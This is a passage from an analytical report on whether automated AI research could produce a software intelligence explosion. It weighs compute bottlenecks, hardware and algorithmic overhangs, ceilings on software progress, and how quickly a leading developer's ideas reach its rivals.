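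Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a randomised trial in which a company gives its teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. The company could not hire a hundred times as many people, but AI agents could supply the labour, which would make the trial cheaper. Ho and Whitfill propose varying only the compute that each researcher gets. This works equally well for estimating σ, because a team with its normal staff and 1% of its normal compute has the same ratio of labour to compute as a team with normal compute and a hundred times the staff. The progress of a team with 1% of its normal compute would fall by a factor of 50 if σ is 0.5, 27 if it is 0.7, 17 if it is 0.83, and 10 if it is 1. These differences are large enough to detect with a moderate number of teams, and the trial would save compute.

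The company would also have to test each team's discoveries on larger models. If the discoveries of teams with little compute held up as well as the others, experiments would not have to grow with the largest training runs, and experiments that use less compute would relax the limit. If their benefits shrank at larger sizes, the frontier-experiments version would be closer to the truth. Only a few companies could complete the test, because it ends with a full-size training run.

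Besides costing less, a trial with AI agents would measure how well AI labour can replace experiments. This is what matters after full automation, and it may differ from how well human labour can replace them. But agents that waste compute on careless experiments would make σ look low, and a later model with better judgement might do much more with the same amount, so the company would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models.

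## Check whether hardware is waiting for ideas or ideas for hardware

A shortage of compute for experiments slows the search for new ideas. Once a developer has found an idea, its value depends on the available hardware. Some ideas work well on the chips the developer already owns, while others achieve little until it builds a larger cluster, the group of chips that work together on a training run.

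In a hardware overhang, developers have already installed hardware that a new algorithm could immediately use. In an algorithmic overhang, researchers already know the ideas, or could easily find them, but these won't bring gains until somebody installs more hardware.

In a hardware overhang, a developer that finds a way to get ten times as much out of its chips gains as soon as it has retrained its models, while its rivals gain nothing until they learn the method. In an algorithmic overhang, the gains go to whoever owns the next large cluster. A developer with brilliant researchers but an average cluster has little advantage there over a rival that knows the same ideas, and may fall behind one with more chips.

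Writers use "hardware overhang" and "compute overhang" in different ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page by a group that studies the future of AI, is about running AI systems rather than training them. If the hardware to run many powerful systems exists before the software does, many such systems will probably exist soon after the first. The blog post *Taboo "compute overhang"* says the term has no agreed definition and suggests calling the overhang large if developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Second Thoughts includes in the overhang everything that AI companies could draw on when ChatGPT came out, such as factories that made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games.

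The answer can depend on the definition. A developer whose chips are all busy has no spare hardware for a larger training run, but it could still run a huge number of AI researchers by reassigning chips that serve its customers.

### Which past ideas needed more hardware

An earlier study of hundreds of language models estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas produced this gain and whether they would also have produced it on small computers.

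They began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to measure its effect. They replaced modern components of a small Transformer with older versions. These components included the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's numbers during training) and the method of encoding each word's position. Then they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. For most components, the difference was less than twofold.

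The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results suggested that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main design for language models before 2017. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly at small scale, the Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient. They then included rough estimates from other studies for three things they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and models that use only some of their parts for each word. This brought the total gain to a factor of about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

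Most of the missing gain appeared when they made the models larger. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to 20 to 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and compared how fast each kind improved. Both kinds followed a power law. If *C* is training compute and the excess error is the prediction error above the lowest level any model could reach, then:

- Transformer: excess error falls in proportion to *C*^−0.093
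- LSTM: excess error falls in proportion to *C*^−0.067

To match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two, which grows as *C*^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the models improved, and at the scale of 2017's models it would have been about 77-fold.

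A Transformer with four components reverted to earlier versions improved with compute almost as fast as a modern one (the older design's exponent was −0.089), so the newer versions gave about the same gain at every size.

The other improvement that grew with scale was a correction to a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Under the 2020 rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make its model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. A 2022 study found that the developer should instead increase both to about 3.2 times their previous size. The two rules gave similar results at the scales the 2020 researchers tested, so the mistake began to matter much only when developers trained larger models.

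The table gives the gains that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 training runs. The shares are in logarithms, so each doubling counts equally.

| Change | Gain in training efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose gain does not grow with scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

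Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. The lower rate fits the 76-fold gain over 11 years, but the higher one exceeds the 2.1 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues give in the revised version of their paper. Even at 2.1 times a year, the gain over a decade is about 1,700-fold at the frontier, compared with 58-fold at small scale.

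The difference is much smaller between two leading developers. If both used the Transformer and one had twice the other's training compute, it would gain about 1.3 times as much from switching from LSTMs, or 2.4 times as much with ten times the compute. Ideas of this kind add to the advantage of having more chips, but they add little between developers with similar amounts of compute.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

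The training runs of 2023 used roughly 100,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in these experiments, so a small error in the exponents greatly changes the estimated total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured result for small models fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the gain.

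The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. They also did not test the effect of data, which some researchers consider the main source of progress, or of anything newer than 2023. That leaves out the methods that teach models to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain from those methods is equivalent to ten times the training compute.

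The small scale of the study's final experiments weakens the case for a compute bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues ran them in three days on eight chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017, and the difference between the exponents was already visible. If small runs can show which designs will do well at large scale, researchers need fewer large runs. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew that the Transformer had won. Researchers looking for its successor would have to test many candidates this way, and some candidates might do worse than existing designs until they reached a size that only a few companies can afford.

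### Progress without new ideas

If a method's advantage grows with compute, measured software progress can continue after researchers stop having ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of identical Transformers trained with ever more compute. Every model in the series uses the same method, so algorithmic efficiency doesn't rise when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, but it appears to rise by 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM.

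So part of an apparent software lead may be a hardware lead. For the same reason, past growth in efficiency, on which the estimates of r are based, is a poor guide to progress on fixed chips.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, however, says the finding could plausibly support an argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion. The argument against is that the feedback loop runs on a fixed stock of chips, so the progress that used to come from adding chips would stop. The argument in favour is that today's clusters are already large enough for a new architecture to bring big gains immediately. If somebody in 2012 had owned the hardware of 2023, switching to the Transformer would have brought a gain of several hundredfold within one training run. Developers now own far more hardware than that, and could use another architecture of this kind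 on all of it at once. Gundlach and colleagues think future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures, which have been rare. An automated workforce could search for one much harder than people have, but nobody knows whether one exists.

A discovery like this would threaten the balance of power more than a steady stream of small improvements would. A rival that missed a few small improvements would be slightly behind, but one without the new architecture might need hundreds of times as much compute to keep up.

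### When better algorithms stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues use two toy models to show how much depends on the kind of algorithm. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms, *T* the training compute and *C* the resulting capability. The usual assumption is:

C = A · T

Doubling *A* then always doubles capability, even if *T* never changes. Their alternative is an extreme case of algorithms that need scale:

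C = min(A, T) · T

This model uses the smaller of *A* and *T*. While *A* is below *T*, it gives the same result as the usual model. Once *A* passes *T*, further improvements in algorithms leave capability at *T*². The table uses invented numbers.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
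| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| 400 | 400 | 160,000 | 160,000 |

Between the second and third rows, the developer makes its algorithms four times as good. Under the usual assumption, its AIs become four times as capable. In the model with the minimum, capability doesn't change, so the developer's AI researchers get no better and the feedback loop stops. The new algorithms are an algorithmic overhang. When the developer doubles its compute in the fourth row, capability quadruples, because the extra chips also let it use algorithms it had but couldn't use before.

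Now suppose the leader's algorithms are rated 400 and the follower's 100. If each has training compute of 100, the leader is four times as capable under the usual assumption, but the two are equal in the model with the minimum. If only the follower then builds a larger cluster, with compute of 400, the two become equal under the usual assumption. In the model with the minimum, the follower leads by 40,000 to 10,000 despite its worse algorithms.

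The leader's unused ideas still have value, though. If both developers build clusters of 400, the leader is four times as capable in either model. A software explosion that seemed to stall for lack of chips could therefore leave the leader with ideas that open a gap in capability when its next cluster is ready. The follower would have until then to find or copy them.

Real algorithms lie between the two models. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as *C*^0.39, but the Transformer was already several times as efficient in tiny models. On fixed hardware, the gains from better algorithms would probably shrink gradually rather than stop at one point. Nobody has measured how close today's developers are to the stage where this would matter.

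### Did researchers find what they were looking for?

Past algorithms may have needed large amounts of compute because researchers expected to have more of it. Training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year, so a method that worked well on the next cluster was more useful than one that saved compute on an old computer. Cunningham and colleagues ask why we don't live in a world where researchers know exactly which design would lead to superintelligence but lack the chips to run it. They answer that without the chips, nobody has an incentive to look for such a design or could check that it worked.

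On this view, researchers adjust to the hardware they expect. If compute stopped growing, or if a company limited its AI researchers to a fixed set of chips, researchers would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A rapid software explosion would still be possible, even though the algorithms of the past ten years would have contributed little to one on fixed hardware.

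The NanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support. On a fixed set of eight chips, its contributors made training more than four times as fast each year, well above the 1.5 times a year that Cunningham and colleagues give for small scale. But the two figures measure different things. The speedrun measures training time, so contributors also gained from programs that used the chips better. They also tuned everything to one small model and one target, and could borrow ideas from companies with far larger clusters.

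The reply is also less useful to a leader than it first appears. A developer that wants the world's most capable model will train it on its largest cluster, so it needs ideas that work at that scale. Methods for small models would help it mainly by reducing the compute needed for experiments or by letting it run more AI researchers.

### The overhang in 2026

In 2026, few idle chips are available for trying new ideas. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but Second Thoughts reported in the second quarter that demand was growing faster. AI companies, especially Anthropic, were tightening customers' usage limits. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips, which had been falling, began to rise sharply. One analyst expected AI to take more than half of the world's memory chip production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. The spare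 factory capacity that existed in 2022 is therefore running out too.

xAI could not make good use of its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it over to Anthropic. A shortage can strengthen a leader in this way, because chips go to the company that can earn the most with them.

Chips already in use can still be an overhang, because a new method may get more out of them. If a developer halves the compute needed for each answer, it frees half the chips that serve its customers. In a shortage, it can put those chips to use the same day, which makes the idea more valuable to it.

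We have less evidence on whether new ideas need more hardware before they help. Developers know how much their new methods gain at different scales, but they don't publish it. Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales, which would show how much of the recent progress depended on larger clusters. If a method's gain stayed the same from small runs to large ones, that would suggest the method also helps when the number of chips is fixed.

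### How many AI researchers the chips could run

The largest overhang is probably in running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues based their estimate that a leading developer could run at least millions of them on OpenAI, which has enough inference chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In a test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. So:

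10^13 tokens a day / 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million tokens per researcher-day.

The estimate assumes today's running costs, but an expert-level model may well cost more. The price of a given level of capability falls quickly, but Second Thoughts quotes a commentator who points out that the best capabilities available at any time have been getting more expensive for years. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI uses all its inference chips for research, leaving none for customers. If the model cost ten times as much to run and the company set aside a tenth of those chips for research, the central estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000. That is still many times the few thousand researchers a leading company employs.

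The number also grows while no model is good enough. At 3.3-fold a year, a two-year delay would make the first automated workforce about 11 times as large, even without any improvement in software. AI Impacts described this situation in 2018, except that the hardware is now used for other work until the software is ready.

The first developer whose model could do expert-level research could run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, and perhaps millions, on the chips it already has. It would have to give up some revenue, and a shortage of compute for experiments might limit progress to a few times today's pace. But its rivals also have chips they could use this way. One with as much hardware could run an equally large workforce once its own model reached the same level, so the leader would have more researchers only for the length of its time lead.

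## Set the limits on how far and how fast software can improve

How much a leader can do with its AI researchers before a rival has as many depends on how far and how fast software can still improve. The research equation doesn't help much here because it lets software improve without limit when r is above 1, while in practice software has a ceiling and research takes time.

### Where a ceiling could come from

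Engineers know how far some parts of an AI system can improve. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, unless somebody finds a method that needs fewer calculations.

Mathematicians have proved limits for some methods too. Any program that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs about 19 million, so even a superhuman programmer could reduce the number of comparisons by less than 3%. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computation in a neural network, and the proven limits on it are much weaker. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices by the school method takes a trillion multiplications, but nobody has proved that the task requires more than a few hundred million. Known practical methods close only a small part of that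 gap.

Nobody has proved a useful limit on learning efficiency, and we don't know the least compute that could train a system to do an expert's work. But people learn to be experts, so the limit must be at least as high as the efficiency of the human brain.

Some kinds of progress may also reach their ceiling before others. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs gains in both efficiency and capability, so a low ceiling on how efficiently models can run could end it even if models could still become much more capable.

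### Comparing AI training with human learning

The most detailed estimate of the ceiling is in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. They estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations, and assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10^28. If this AI then needs as much computation as a human expert to do the same work, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than a person's, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Both figures are uncertain, so they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude for this gap.

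They then list reasons why human learning is itself inefficient, with a guess at how much each one matters.

| Reason | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| The brain receives too little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Most of what a person learns has little to do with AI research | 3 to 10 times |
| Teaching material could be much better | 3 to 300 times |
| The brain has physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
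| Nobody has all the gene variants that help with thinking | 3 to 10 times |
| Evolution did not find the best way to learn | 3 to 30 times |
| People have to coordinate through language | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the 14 to 10 because they may have counted some gains twice. Adding the gap between AI and human learning puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software of the first fully automated developer.

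The first row affects the upper end most, and it is doubtful. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. If each connection counts as a parameter, the usual rule for language models, about 20 pieces of text per parameter, implies that it would need 2 × 10^15. But that rule comes from experiments on Transformers, and Davidson and Houlden accept that brains may follow a completely different one. Without this row, the other gains multiply to three to nine orders of magnitude.

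Past progress also gives some reason for caution. One study estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, which is a little over four orders of magnitude, and most of it probably depended on growing hardware. Reaching the middle of the range, 11 orders of magnitude, would require far more progress than that on a fixed stock of chips.

The comparison also leaves out the work of finding a good learning method. A person starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while AI researchers would have to discover something as good, so even if software can improve a great deal, it may not do so soon.

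### A simulation of the explosion

Davidson and Houlden used this range in a simulation, which starts when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips never grows. They drew random values for four inputs and ran the model many times:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
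| r, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude to the ceiling | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In 57% of the runs, AI made at least as much progress in one year as it would in three years at the recent pace. In 18%, it made at least ten years' worth in one year. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of three years' progress within four months at about 40%. GPT-2 and ChatGPT were about three years apart.

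These years of progress include the usual gains from additional hardware, which Davidson and Houlden take to be half the total. With hardware fixed, software would therefore have to improve six times as fast as it has recently, on average over the year, to make three years of progress in one. That would be impossible if scarce compute for experiments capped research at five times today's pace, the cautious assumption from the discussion of σ. Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1, which means there is no cap. Their 60% therefore depends on assuming that compute is not a strong bottleneck, though a cap of 32 times today's pace would still allow the same result.

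The ceiling affects progress long before software reaches it. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of those doublings, and progress slows from then on. With the median inputs, each doubling makes progress only about 3.5% faster even at the start, so nearly all the speed comes from AI taking over the research and very little from the feedback loop that follows. If r starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for almost 60% of the doublings. Davidson and Houlden think that fitting ten years of progress into one requires both a distant ceiling and an r that stays high until software is close to it.

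The evidence for the immediate speed-up is thin, considering how much depends on it. In a survey of five researchers, estimates of the speed-up averaged five times for AI progress as a whole, equivalent to about ten times for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the total for software came to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of eight times, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. In another version of the simulation, AI took over the work gradually, and the simulation started earlier, with a higher r and a more distant ceiling. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%.

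The steady fall in r is also a guess. Davidson and Houlden say that returns could stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling, or could fall much earlier if further improvements require huge experiments.

### Generation time

Some models put no ceiling on growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates fully automated software research with a little automation elsewhere in the economy. In the simulation, growth reaches a singularity, a point at which it becomes infinite, within six years. Ord doesn't think anybody in the field expects literally infinite growth, but he asks what it would take for progress even to follow such a curve.

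His answer depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once round the loop from one AI system to a better one. The research equation treats improvement as continuous, so every small discovery makes the AI researchers better at once. Ord instead counts generations. If A_n is the level of AI after n generations and T_n is how long the nth one takes, then:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

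time after n generations = T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n

Suppose every generation takes three months. The first makes AI 10 times as good, the second a further 100 times, the third 1,000 times and the fourth 10,000 times. After a year, AI is 10^10 times as good. That improvement is enormous but finite, because only four generations fit into a year, however fast the gains grow.

Now suppose that each generation only doubles the level of AI but takes half as long as the one before: three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and so on. The infinite series of generation times adds up to six months, so AI would double infinitely many times in that period. The same would happen with any other pattern of generation times whose total stays finite. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

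The continuous formula is least reliable for the fastest part of an explosion. Near the end of the 17-month calculation, software was doubling every two weeks. If each generation still took three months, keeping that pace would require about six and a half doublings per generation, a 90-fold improvement, and the researchers would have to find all of it before the better model could help them.

Ord thinks each generation of improvements probably takes some minimum time. An AI agent can rewrite its own tools and instructions in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system, so he expects the gains to run out quickly. Improving pretraining, the main phase of training, takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. He thinks AI progress could plausibly speed up while AI takes over the work from people, settle at a fast but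 steady rate when generations can't get any shorter, and slow down near a ceiling.

A floor would also limit the capability gap, because the gap stops growing once both developers are improving at the same steady rate. If software doubled every month and the follower stayed four months behind, the leader would stay 16 times ahead until its own progress slowed.

### Training runs

The most obvious limit on how fast software can improve is the length of training runs. Chan and colleagues say that the longest now take three months or more. But a developer can use better software to shorten them. If a new method halves the compute needed for training, the developer can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time.

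In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of software progress. His median guess is that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because one doubling goes into halving the training time. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

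This assumes that developers have already shortened their training runs by the time AI does all the research. Davidson also tried a simple model in which automation comes suddenly, with software already improving about ten times as fast as it does today. The table gives the months until software becomes infinitely good in that model.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
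|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The last row also starts from a faster pace than the others. In the middle row, if there were no retraining, a follower four months behind would begin its own explosion only a month before the leader's ended. If training took 100 days, the follower would begin a year before the leader's ended. Long training runs therefore give a follower more time to respond while the leader is still improving.

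A developer can also improve a model, or make it cheaper to run, without training it from scratch. Davidson thinks such improvements could allow a very fast explosion. Chan and colleagues agree that this might avoid the delay but say it is unclear how far such improvements can go. They know of no direct evidence on how much these time-consuming processes would slow research.

### Work that cannot be done in parallel

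Even if chips are plentiful and training runs are short, a million AI researchers may not find enough useful work to do at the same time. The research equation sets no such limit. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers still make progress 1,000 times as fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible. For example, he argues that no number of engineers could double a robot-making factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, implement and test one improvement before moving on to the next. He proposes that useful research effort is limited by either the number of researchers or the technology for dividing up their work, whichever is scarcer. One such technology is a system that coordinates many AI agents on one project.

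The outcome then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual condition for acceleration, r > 1, still holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

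AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time gain when AI takes over research. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

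Some computations also have to run in sequence. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making contain steps that depend on earlier ones and cannot be run efficiently in parallel. More chips let a developer run more of these computations at once, but only faster chips or better methods make each one finish sooner. We can't infer from this how much of AI research consists of such steps.

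This limit would reduce the advantage of a leader with more chips than its rivals. Once they all had more AI researchers than they could use, the leader's extra ones would add nothing. But a leader that was better at dividing up the work could still pull ahead.

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. The test would show when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools help. Until someone runs it, we have little basis for estimating the limit.

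### Running out of data

New internet data will probably be too scarce after 2028 to sustain even today's rate of progress, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for AI systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, developers already let models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research suits this approach quite well, because an agent can make a change and measure whether training improves. Biology often requires slower and more expensive real-world experiments.

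Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that data bottlenecks would slow a software explosion without stopping it from accelerating. It treats the quantity of data as a minor concern, because better software needs less data to reach the same capability, and researchers can reuse data across many experiments.

Data quality is a bigger problem. Developers now pay experts to demonstrate their work, or have models rebuild software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or setting itself harder problems. Forethought expects this to slow every later step by about the same proportion. Two steps that would have taken four months and one month might instead take six months and six weeks, so the second would still be faster.

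New methods cause a similar delay. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of human-written articles and programs, but a method that AI has just invented has no such literature. One paper about it would not be enough, since language models are trained on between 100,000 and a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. An AI developer would have to generate many varied examples or find a way for models to learn from fewer. Forethought would be surprised if these problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

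The assumption that every step is slowed equally is weak. If each new level of ability takes more compute per useful example than the last, the delay grows, and progress may stop accelerating. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that generating data already takes around 20% of compute. If that share rose on fixed hardware, less compute would be left for experiments.

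Forethought also concedes that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. If so, part of the historical r reflects a kind of progress that becomes harder once AI passes human experts. The need for data could also delay the start of an explosion, because AI must first learn to do research. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, told Transformer that this will definitely slow things down. A reader of Forethought's article argued that acceleration might be hard until AI can learn from roughly as few examples as people do, because choosing good experiments requires judgement that keeps up with a changing field.

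*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes another kind of possible limit, the "Abstraction Barrier". On this hypothesis, AI trained mainly on human work may be unable to go beyond existing human concepts. This would cap progress rather than slow it, and it would affect every developer that trained its models this way.

The need for data could also keep a leader's advantage narrow for a while. A model that was superhuman at AI research would still have to learn the details of other jobs. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in each job could record over 300 years of experience in four months, but companies may refuse to share such data. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. A rival might catch up in software during that year, before the leader's advantage had spread through the economy.

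### What a ceiling means for a follower

Once the leader reaches a ceiling that its rivals share, a follower four months behind on the same path catches up four months later. The ceiling also limits how large the gap can become before then. If the best possible software is 100 times as good as the follower's present software, the leader can never be more than 100 times ahead.

A higher limit on software improvement gives the leader more time. If software doubles every month, a 100-fold improvement takes less than seven months, but an improvement of 11 orders of magnitude takes about three years. The leader could use those years to buy more chips or to stop its rival from catching up.

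If compute for experiments were seriously short, the height of the ceiling would hardly matter, because the leader would slow down far below it and the follower could catch up there. With r at 1.2, the calculated bursts improved software 7-fold when σ was 0.7 and 64-fold when σ was 0.83, while even the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for the ceiling is a millionfold improvement.

Some limits, though, apply only to developers using a particular design. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of algorithm on the same chips. A leader that had exhausted one design might find another and start improving again, while a follower that knew only the old design would stop at the old limit until it learned about the new design or discovered it independently.

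## Estimate how quickly ideas reach rivals

To use a design the leader has found, a follower has to learn that it exists, get it working and train a model with it. The diffusion delay covers all these steps, starting from the day the leader first has the idea working. It can be longer than the leader's time lead because a follower also makes its own discoveries, some of which the leader has already made.

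Many ideas take at least as long to reach rivals as it takes to train a new model. Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day the rival released its model would need a new training run of, say, three months to use them. Ideas that improve an existing model can spread faster.

### Papers, staff and talk

A published paper can give rivals the whole method, but companies often publish late or not at all. In late 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 far outdid its competitors at predicting the shapes of proteins, but outsiders knew only the outline of its design until DeepMind published the details in July 2021. Developers of open-weight models tend to share more of their methods. DeepSeek, for example, has described a design that reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and a way to train models by trial and error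 with less computation. But the leader reads these papers too, so they do little to help a follower catch up.

People who change employers bring unpublished methods with them, and they know which experiments failed. Epoch AI notes that they move in both directions, for instance from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral, but also from universities to the richest companies. Those companies can outbid the rest. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Nobody seems to have measured how long ideas take to spread this way. A new employee could explain an idea in an afternoon, so most of the delay is probably the wait until somebody leaves.

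Talk between researchers can spread ideas faster, and it favours companies whose staff live near one another. Epoch thinks the rich companies around San Francisco probably benefit most. OpenAI and Anthropic are both there, so an idea probably travels between them sooner than it reaches Moonshot in Beijing.

Economists have tried to measure how much firms in general gain from each other's research. In one study that Epoch cites, a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology did 10% more research. That is a substantial benefit, but it hardly suggests that other firms' research could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

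### What a product gives away

Rivals can also learn from a finished product, because it shows that something is possible and so worth trying. For example, a small team of academics knew the general approach behind AlphaFold 2 but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within about seven months they had built RoseTTAFold, which scored roughly 80% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch estimates that they used about half as much training compute as DeepMind. They published on the same day as DeepMind, so reconstructing most of the idea took no longer than waiting for the paper.

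The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a more recent case. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. At the end of March, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the full version of o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, scoring 144.6 to o1's 142.7, according to Epoch AI's table. These rivals' models therefore came between four and six and a half months after OpenAI's first. DeepSeek may have used only a tenth of o1's training compute, though the estimate for o1 is speculative.

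Anthropic may have needed much less time than that to get the idea to work. Epoch's author has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, it spent most of the five months before releasing its own model on other work, such as training and testing. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and the delay should include that time too.

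A follower can also be slow because it isn't trying. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, notes that Google seemed far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor again about a year and a half later. Google had the chips and the researchers but had not yet concentrated them on language models. The leading companies now watch one another closely, so a delay that long is less likely today.

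These cases are famous partly because the new ability was so visible. Most progress is harder to see. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put a single company's efficiency gains at about fourfold a year. These gains come from many small and medium-sized changes to models, training data and tools. A rival sees the lower prices or the better model but not the changes behind them, so it may never copy most of them and has to find its own.

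Some of the leader's improvements wouldn't help a rival anyway. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classifies many improvements as optimisations for a particular hardware configuration or model size. A company that trains smaller models on different chips would have to repeat that work even if it had the leader's code.

### Training on a rival's answers

A follower can copy what a model does without knowing how its developer made it. In distillation, a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do the same. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' outputs in coordinated campaigns, as Uren (2026) notes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

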